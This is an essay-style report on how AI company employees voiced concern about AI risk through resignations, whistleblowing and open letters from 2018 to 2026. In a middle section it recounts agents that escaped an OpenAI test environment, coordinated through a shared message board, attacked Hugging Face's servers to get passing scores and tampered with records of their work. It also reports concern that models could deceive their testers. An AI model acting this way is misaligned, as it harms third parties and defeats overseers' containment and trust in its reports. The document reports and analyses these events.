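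The best sign of a recent change is Axios' reporting, which drew on staff at the same companies throughout 2026. Early in the year, Axios reported that most people at these companies were still confident they could steer the technology without damaging society. By September, dozens of insiders had sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned" for months, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. In November, several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people who knew about the unreleased models feared that executives would put profits first. Worried employees are more likely to call reporters, but that was also true early in the year, so the change in tone is more informative than any single report.

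### Worries at each stage of deployment

Employees' concerns also became more varied as companies found new uses for AI. In 2018 Google's staff objected mainly to particular customers. Some opposed Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned over a censored search engine that Google was planning for China and later abandoned. These employees could object even if they thought the software was reliable and easy to control, and some might have objected more strongly if it worked well.

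After ChatGPT's release, companies hurried to launch competing products, and staff began to complain that nobody had tested them properly. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tried the chatbot Bard before its release called it a "pathological liar" and worse than useless. AIWI's collection of 22 whistleblower cases includes that of Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee who warned in 2024 that the company's image generator produced violent and harmful pictures. Microsoft changed the product, and Jones kept his job. In AIWI's more recent cases, anonymous insiders said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and that xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025.

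Once hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, the conversations themselves became a concern. Unlike Weizenbaum in 1976, the companies had data on this. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. AIWI's cases from the same period include an internal Meta policy that allowed chatbots to engage with children in a sensual way. When OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned, worried that the company would be tempted to exploit what users had confided.

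More recent worries concern the models' behaviour during development. One researcher told Mills that if developers keep making models smarter, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and many current safety methods will then stop working. Longer testing can address complaints about a rushed launch, but it helps less against a model that can deceive its testers.

The automation of AI research adds a concern about speed. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for misaligned models at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that at the current pace, new models would make the consequences of misuse and misalignment more serious every couple of weeks. He feared that work to reduce these risks might not keep up.

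Older worries about military and government use of AI persisted. In three of AIWI's cases from 2025 and early 2026, such use went ahead without visible internal oversight. The cases involved Anthropic, xAI and the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. An employee in 2026 could object to a contract, a launch date, a companion chatbot or a training run, and most of these objections were not available in 2018. Complaints would therefore have grown somewhat even if the average employee had become no more anxious.

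AIWI suggests that the number of cases has risen. It lists 16 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, compared with six named ones that began between 2018 and 2024. But it selected these from more than 70 cases it found, relied on public information and did not ask the companies for their side. More journalists also cover AI companies full-time, so more complaints get into print. OpenAI and xAI account for 11 of the 16 anonymous cases, which could reflect worse conduct or more leaks at those companies.

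### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment in July 2026 and then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Each agent was a running copy of a model that used software tools to work on a task. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them to test how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. Some of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

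The first accounts of the attack on Hugging Face mentioned one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI then brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

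OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the attack grew out of these agents' efforts to get a passing score anyway. According to the investigators, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. More than 90% of those active on the shared message board at the height of the attack still joined in.

The incident combined several things staff had worried about. A model gamed its reward, an unreleased model caused harm, and containment failed. More than two years earlier, an anonymous employee had told Gladstone that containment might fail in much the same way at their own company. Less alarmingly, although some agents tried to tamper with the records of their work, their written reasoning in the cases the investigators saw was about fooling the automated scoring program and never about fooling people.

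Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and its comments led them to change emphasis and tone. They say that, apart from omissions they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They concentrated on one week in July, and their remit excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's handling of the matter. Outsiders therefore have an independent account of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI to judge how well the company responded.

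Anthropic also reported similar incidents, in which agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR documented dozens more across all the major companies, according to The Decoder. In September OpenAI announced six further instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). A company that starts searching its records for such behaviour will find more of it, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of whether models are getting worse. But the disclosures gave employees who had not worked on the tests specific incidents to discuss with their colleagues.

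The incidents "spooked" researchers inside the laboratories, Fortune (2026) wrote, and both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, posted in September that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and that he was not sure (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating what AI can do.

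These statements are more informative than another quotation from a worried employee, because Clark and Rahtz each compare their present view with their own earlier one, which no survey of staff has done. But they are only two people, and employees who are as worried as they were last year rarely announce it. Both men were also talking about the speed of progress, so the Hugging Face incident may have had little to do with their change of mind.

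The investigation later became part of a dispute about whether staff could speak freely. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

### What the number of signatures can show

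Fortune based its claim that concern was "ramping up" on the July petition, which more than 1,300 people had signed by September. Signature counts are the only figures on staff concern that can be compared across years, and they appear to show a large increase. OpenAI is the best company for testing that comparison, because its employees signed prominent letters in both June 2024 and July 2026.

Four current and seven former OpenAI employees signed the 2024 letter, when the company had about 1,200 staff, according to press reports. In July 2026, 330 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the end of its first day, according to a copy of the signatory list, and the number later reached 394. The company had grown a great deal by then. The table uses an assumed staff of 6,000, a round figure chosen only for the calculation.

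| OpenAI | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees who signed | 4 | 394 |
| Staff | about 1,200 | 6,000 (assumed) |
| Share who signed | 0.3% | 6.6% |

With a staff of 4,500, the second share would be 8.8%, and with 8,000 it would be 4.9%. On any of these assumptions, the share grew at least fourteenfold in two years. Including the seven former employees in 2024 would raise the first share to 0.9%, but the staff total used to calculate it doesn't include people who had left.

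The share could have risen this far even if no employee had become more worried, for several reasons.

As a company's staff grows, the number of employees who sign warnings rises even if the share who sign stays the same. At the 2024 rate, 20 people on a staff of 6,000 would have signed. The share of worried employees would also rise, without anyone changing their mind, if OpenAI hired faster for its safety teams than for the rest of the business or recruited people who had read years of news about AI risk before applying.

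Many people will sign a warning only if enough others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that when people have thresholds like this, groups with almost identical opinions can behave very differently. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had 1,200 staff in one year and 6,000 in a later year, and 10% were worried enough to sign each time. One in 20 of the worried employees would sign whatever anyone else did, and the rest would sign once they saw 25 signatures. With 1,200 staff, six of the 120 worried employees would sign and the others would hold back. With 6,000 staff, 30 of the 600 worried employees would sign first, which is enough for the rest to join them. The share of staff who sign would rise from 0.5% to 10%, although the proportion who were worried stayed the same. A larger staff can therefore raise the share who sign as well as the number.

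The 2026 statement made a milder request than the 2024 letter. It was addressed to the US government, whereas the letter criticised the companies and asked them to let employees warn the public. If 1% of staff would sign an accusation against their employer and 10% would sign a request to a government, the share who signed would be ten times higher for the second text, even if concern had not changed. The two texts also concern different subjects. An employee who was very worried about AI in 2024 but satisfied with their freedom to say so would have had no reason to sign the letter.

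OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Their employees supplied 863 of the first 1,134 signatures, or 76%. A company's endorsement makes signing safer, but it may also put pressure on employees who would rather not sign, since their managers can see whose names are missing. Fewer Google and Meta employees signed, but that could be explained solely by the fact that most of them do other work, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic exist mainly to build frontier AI.

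The anonymous signatures allow a rough check on these explanations. In 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names. On the first day of signing in 2026, 267 of the 1,134 signers did, or 24%. Anonymous signers can't win a manager's approval and have less need of colleagues' protection, so approval and safety in numbers should matter less to them. If OpenAI's signers were typical, about 78 of its first 330 were anonymous. That is 1.3% of a staff of 6,000, about four times the 2024 rate. This increase is much smaller than the twentyfold one, and the milder request could explain all of it.

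## Resigning in public

An employee risks little by signing a petition that hundreds of colleagues have already signed. One who resigns gives up a salary, any unvested shares, and access to the unreleased models and internal debates that made them worth hearing. Former employees can criticise the company by name and talk to reporters without asking the press office, but confidentiality agreements still apply after they leave, and OpenAI's exit contracts long restricted criticism as well.

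People who resign also lose their say in the decisions they object to. As Hirschman would predict, a safety team that loses its most worried researcher may be easier to overrule. City Ethics, a website about local government, calls it "voice after exit" when officials resign and then speak out, and argues that a resignation without it has little or no effect.

### Two precedents from weapons research

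Norbert Wiener protested in 1947 by refusing a request rather than resigning. He had worked on an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the war, as *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts. A scientist at an aircraft company later asked him for a copy of a wartime paper to use in a guided missile project. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) answered that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, handing out scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. His claim about guided missiles was too sweeping, since armed forces later used them against aircraft, ships and tanks.

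Wiener kept his post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and admitted that the company could get the paper from the government anyway. He published the letter so that other scientists would know of it and make their own decisions if they faced similar requests.

In 1985, David Parnas resigned from the panel advising the Pentagon on software for President Reagan's missile shield, giving up pay of $1,000 a day, according to *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985). He submitted eight short essays with his resignation letter, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

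Parnas's main argument was that nobody could test the system before the battle it was built for. In most traditional engineering, a small change in a system's input causes a small change in its output, so engineers can test a few conditions and trust the results in between. But software can be in far more states than anyone can test, and a small change may have a huge effect. Programmers therefore make software reliable by using it and repairing what fails. He recalled seeing debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile attack might last half an hour, which would leave no time for repairs.

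Parnas was hard to dismiss as an opponent of weapons, because he had helped write software for a Navy fighter-bomber and remained a Navy consultant. Commander James Offutt, of the Pentagon's missile-defence office, told Mohr it was "probably true" that existing programming methods would not be reliable, but said that the panel's job was to find better ones and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Charles Seitz, another panel member, said he was not convinced either way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. Gordon (1985), in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, reported that Parnas repeated his case to a congressional committee in December. His resignation drew attention to the essays, which other programmers could judge on their merits.

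### What protest does to a career

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck tried to measure how public protest affected the later careers of senior officials who resigned. Shapiro (1976) summarises and criticises the book in *Book Review*. Weisband and Franck classed officials as protesters if they publicly criticised the government between six months before leaving and two years after. In the United States, only 3% of protesters later regained a post at least as senior, compared with 20% of those who left quietly. In Britain, 45% of protesters did so, compared with 42% of quiet leavers. Over half of British resigners went public, but fewer than one in ten Americans did. Weisband and Franck attributed these differences to British ministers' seats in Parliament, which let them keep a platform and a political career when they leave the cabinet.

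Shapiro doubted that such statistics could show much. A protester might not return because of the protest, because a different party had taken office, or because he no longer wanted the work. Shapiro also disputed that protesters are more principled than people who resign quietly, since some overestimate their own importance and want the public to vindicate them.

AI researchers have some of the British ministers' advantages because rival companies compete to hire them, though researchers who condemn every leading company have fewer employers to choose from. Jan Leike, who accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in May 2024, joined Anthropic within two weeks. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and left in 2021, returned in September 2026 to join its board and safety committee, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

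### Departures from OpenAI and Google, 2020 to 2024

The most consequential group to leave a frontier company gave no public warning about AI risk. In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving, and that he and several colleagues planned a new project that would probably focus more on research than on products. OpenAI said it supported the move. The group founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei later said that arguing with someone else's vision for a company is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

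The OpenAI employees who left to found Anthropic gained far more influence over AI than they would have from a letter of protest. They also gave OpenAI another rival to race against, and some later critics of the industry, including former Anthropic staff, blame that race for much of the danger from AI.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, after ten years there. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected Google's business. He had come to believe that machines might surpass people much sooner than he once expected. He said Google had acted very responsibly, and that his praise would be more credible once he no longer worked there. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied that the company remained committed to a responsible approach and was learning to understand emerging risks while innovating boldly.

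Three departures from OpenAI in 2024 differed greatly in how much they told the public.

Ilya Sutskever's farewell message in May contained no complaint, and Altman responded with warm praise. Journalists nevertheless often list him among those who quit over safety. Lichtenberg (2026), for example, writes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that he left amid disputes about safety. Sutskever gave a fuller account of his objections to Altman only in 2025, when he testified in a lawsuit that he had sent OpenAI's independent directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. That complaint was about honesty and management, which may bear on safety, but it is not the same as a warning about AI.

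Leike had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team with Sutskever. The company created the team in 2023 to work on controlling systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research, that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The complaint about computing power was fairly specific because the promise was public, although outsiders could not see how much the team had received. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had much more to do, and that it was committed to doing so. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups.

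Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached building AI as capable as people. He refused to sign its exit contract, even though he then believed this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. When he and others criticised OpenAI that June, the company replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Kokotajlo's warning was about how OpenAI would behave in the future, so no document from 2024 could have proved or disproved it.

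### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma announced that he was leaving Anthropic on 9 February and hoped to study poetry, according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'*. He had led a safeguards research team and worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. In a letter to colleagues, he wrote that "the world is in peril", and not only from AI. He added that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that staff faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most.

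In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore called Sharma's letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma named no decision, product or manager, so Anthropic had nothing definite to answer, and readers could not tell whether he had seen misconduct or only the ordinary compromises of a growing business.

Zoë Hitzig explained her resignation from OpenAI that same week in an essay for the *New York Times*. Her concern, advertisements in ChatGPT, was much narrower. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first advertisements to follow the company's rules. But users had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she thought the need for revenue would gradually lead OpenAI to override those rules. She suggested alternatives, such as free access subsidised by businesses that profit from AI. OpenAI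 said it would label advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and never sell users' conversations to advertisers. The dispute can be settled in a few years by checking whether the rules still hold.

Other staff left with less publicity. Before leaving OpenAI, the economics researcher Tom Cunningham sent colleagues a message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm, Landymore reports. Alex Turner, who worked at Google DeepMind on how to stop AI from killing everyone, left in June 2026. He explained why only after Coxon resigned that September, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*.

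### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon had worked on pre-training, not safety, though some outlets called him a safety researcher, as in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026). The difference matters because he had been helping to make models more capable, so he was criticising work like his own and had no special expertise in making them safe.

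Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reproduced much of the thread. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic did understand, but believed no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to limit their pace, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. He asked other researchers whether they really wanted to put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

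Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He feared it would do so later, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His public statement that neither company was acting responsibly therefore seems less a report of negligence than a judgement that taking part in the race is irresponsible. People can accept or reject that judgement without inside information.

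Neither company immediately responded to reporters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Two of Coxon's former colleagues responded and largely agreed with him.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

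Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% median for loss of control in the 2022 survey of AI researchers. But that survey question set no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that this is a personal estimate, not a company forecast. Other serious researchers put the risk far lower.

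Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise win. He wrote that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no method that aligns them robustly. So far as there is a plan, it is to make each generation good enough at alignment research to align the next one better than people could. Marks also wrote, without giving figures, that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

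Marks stays because he hopes his research will reduce the chance of extinction. He, Hubinger and Coxon agree about the danger but not about what a researcher should do. Those who stay can still improve the safeguards, but their work may also help the company keep racing. Coxon can no longer affect Anthropic's decisions from inside, and he told reporters he was leaving the industry.

### Why one post reached so many people

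Lichtenberg reported that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Other counts support the figure for Coxon, with Axios reporting more than 110 million on 9 September and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reporting more than 150 million a day later. The figures for Leike and Sharma come only from Lichtenberg's article, but Coxon's would still be much larger even if those figures were several times too low.

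View counts do not show how many people saw or read the posts, because X can record several views when one person sees a post more than once, and it does not check whether anyone read it. Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but the number of views cannot establish that.

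Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's and suggests that timing explains the different reactions. When Hinton left Google, data centres were not yet a political issue. By September 2026, many Americans already resented AI companies over electricity bills and jobs. Forlini adds that the attack on Hugging Face had given people a concrete example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Coxon's colleagues also backed him publicly within a day.

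All of this probably helped, but the posts were less alike than Lichtenberg suggests. Leike complained about one company's priorities, while Coxon wrote that his whole industry might kill everyone within about four years. People would probably have shared Coxon's message more widely in any year.

#### Availability cascades

A warning can also spread because people are already discussing it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) start from the finding that people judge an event more likely when they can easily think of examples. If many people discuss a danger, examples come to mind more easily, the danger seems more plausible, and more people discuss it. They call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade and argue that two motives drive it.

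One motive is to learn from others. Suppose people take turns giving their opinions on a claim, and each has a private clue that is right two times in three. If the first two both say the claim is true, the third should agree even if her own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth is in the same position, since the third person's agreement told him nothing new. Everyone after that agrees too, so a million opinions may contain no more information than the first two. When the first two agree, they are wrong one time in five, and so is everyone who follows them.

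The other motive is to gain approval. People may endorse a belief they doubt because those around them seem to hold it. When the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, she gave him a larger audience but no new evidence. Hubinger and Marks, by contrast, see Anthropic's research for themselves, and Kuran and Sunstein note that people with considerable private information may resist a cascade. But local cascades can also form within small groups. At a company whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, staff may find it easier to say that AI could kill everyone than that it won't.

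Kuran and Sunstein write that campaigns that start cascades can overcome public apathy about a neglected problem, but can also cause mass anxiety about trivial risks and produce wasteful laws. The process works the same way for true and false claims. Coxon's 100 million views therefore do not make his warning more likely to be true than Sharma's, or than a warning nobody shared.

### Are the warnings marketing?

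In 2023, critics suspected that executives who warned of extinction were advertising their products, and employees now face the same suspicion. Axios reports the accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours them. Some people read Hubinger's post as "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Others thought the post was a terrible blunder, which is at least as plausible, because few companies would advertise that they have no plan for controlling their product.

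The AI researcher David Krueger answered, in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians published by openparliament.ca, that researchers had held these concerns for decades, long before the companies existed. He added that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. Wiener's 1960 warning supports him, since Wiener had nothing to sell. Companies did not invent the argument, but they could still be using it to sell something.

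Employees who resign publicly may have personal motives. Landymore observes that public resignations often advertise the person leaving or the start-up they are about to join. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, wondered whether Coxon had an ulterior motive, because he never explained how AI would go from hacking a website to destroying humanity.

Coxon's finances are the best available test of this suspicion. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any shares become theirs. He left after four, though he could have waited two more months, collected the shares and published the same post. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. But he still holds equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if frightening people raises the value of every AI company, and he will probably lose money if his warning leads governments to slow the industry down.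 He also gained fame, which can be valuable even to someone who has left the industry.

#### What a sacrifice can prove

A likelihood ratio measures how much such a sacrifice should change anyone's mind. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's earlier odds by this ratio gives its new odds. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates about Coxon or Anthropic.

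Suppose that 4% of researchers who sincerely expect a catastrophe would give up their shares to warn the public, but only 0.2% of those who do not expect one would. Someone who began with even odds that a researcher was sincere should raise them to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%, after the researcher gives up the shares.

Whether the researcher is right is a separate matter. Suppose 60% of researchers would expect a catastrophe if the danger were real, and 40% would expect one even if it were not, because they had read the same books and worked among worried colleagues.

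| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who expect a catastrophe | 60% | 40% |
| All researchers who would give up shares to warn | 2.48% | 1.72% |

Dividing 2.48 by 1.72 gives a ratio of about 1.4, so someone who started with a 50% probability that the danger was real should raise it to 59%. A larger sacrifice would raise it little further. Even if the researcher were certain to be sincere, the probability would be only 60%, because under these assumptions sincere people are often wrong.

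Coxon's OpenAI equity makes the sacrifice less convincing. If 1% of insincere researchers would act as he did, the probability that he is sincere falls from 95% to 80%, but the probability that the danger is real falls only from 59% to 56%. The calculation also assumes that the researcher was chosen in advance, when in fact the public hears about the few who resign in protest and not the thousands who stay. In a large enough workforce, somebody would probably resign whether or not the danger was real.

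Details that outsiders can check would be more persuasive. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and the AI journalist Ian Krietzberg told readers that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company. Forlini also wrote that Coxon proposed no legislation, which is less fair, since his thread raised the idea of a temporary ban. She accepted that a vague post might make it easier for other researchers to speak. Coxon may have been unable to publish more without breaking his confidentiality agreement. Parnas had an easier task in 1985 because his argument depended on how software works, so he could explain it without revealing secrets.

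## Employees' open letters and petitions

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic. More than a thousand other employees of AI companies also signed, and hardly anyone noticed his name. Unlike a resignation, which shows how strongly one person feels, a collective letter shows how many people will agree to a particular text. Its value as evidence therefore depends on who wrote the text and how the organisers gathered the names.

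### How a collective letter works

A few people, usually current or former staff with outside help, write the draft. Employees of several companies organised *Pacing the Frontier* with support from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Managers may also influence the wording, as OpenAI's managers did in that case. The organisers put chief scientists and company founders at the top of the public list because famous names attract other signatories.

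Organisers have to check that signers work where they say they do. The 2023 pause letter had appeared with fake names on it. In 2026 each signer had to use a company email address or send other proof of employment, such as a photograph of a staff badge, as Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) describes. People who passed the check could still appear as "Anonymous", with only their employer's name. This kept their names from the public, but they had to trust the organisers with their identity. A message to a work address also passes through the employer's mail system, so sending a photograph would be safer for anyone hiding from managers.

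Vaguer letters attract more signatures because a single sentence can be enough to make someone refuse to sign. If each claim puts off one in ten of the remaining sympathisers, a letter with one claim keeps 90% of sympathisers and a letter with six keeps about 53%. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that the letter *Pacing the Frontier* was about as explicit as it could be without losing important signers. The letter asked for preparation rather than immediate action, used "pace" where earlier campaigners had used "pause", and did not spell out the threat to human survival.

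A petition with a precise demand can also attract many signatures if the demand suits nearly everyone. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman. He was back within days. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that employees' shares would be worth millions if OpenAI stayed on its commercial course. People who sign letters about risk usually ask their employer to give up money, and few of them threaten to leave.

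### Google staff and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon project to develop software that could pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Employees who learned of the contract wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 people had signed the letter when it reached the press in April 2018. The total later reached about 4,000, just under 5% of the staff of Google's parent company.

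Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review and had a "non-offensive" purpose. The signers had already replied to a similar assurance from management, arguing that the military could easily use the technology to help fly drones and launch weapons once it was delivered. About a dozen employees resigned. In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The company would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

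The signers won most of what they asked for. They had named one contract and the person who could end it, the contract was small by Google's standards, and the company could not easily replace the engineers who objected. But Google's promise to them was not binding, and in February 2025 the company removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Project Maven had continued with other contractors. Scott (2026), in an essay for the news site Truthout, cites a government review that describes the programme using machine learning to identify potential targets.

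### "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"

In June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published a letter about what staff may say. They argued that companies know much more than the public about the dangers of their systems, and that secrecy agreements stop the people best placed to warn about them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which asked companies that develop advanced AI to commit to four principles:

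1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money an employee has already earned.
2. They will set up a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns about risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise such concerns in public, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
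4. They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed. The signers tried to limit it by agreeing that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate internal process if one existed.

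OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline it had created. It had already said it was removing some of the harshest terms from its exit agreements after the news site Vox exposed them in May, so the letter did not prompt that change. Neither company adopted the four principles as written.

Platformer complained that the group offered few details and said little about what safe development would look like in practice. The group's one specific complaint came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who said some OpenAI employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but days later confirmed that it had tested an early version of the model in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the test. The only claim that anyone could check was therefore largely right, although the trial was small and no evidence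 emerged that it had harmed anyone.

### A bill in California and a lawsuit over OpenAI

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies asked California governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill SB 1047. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. The signers wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers.

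Many of these people were contradicting their employers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic, which had obtained amendments, thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A Meta executive objected that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and placed unrealistic duties on developers of open models, the Washington Examiner reported in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

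In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit. An amicus brief lets people outside a lawsuit offer the judge information or arguments. The former employees wrote that control by the non-profit was essential to OpenAI's mission. They also wrote that its leaders had used this structure to reassure and recruit staff, which former employees would know first-hand. Their interests were mixed, though, since at least one of them, Todor Markov, had moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

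OpenAI replied that the non-profit would remain. Later that month, several former employees also joined an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal power over the change. In May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all, which it said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The former employees got much of what they wanted, but so many people were pressing for the same thing that nobody can tell how much their filing contributed.

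### Letters on military use in 2026

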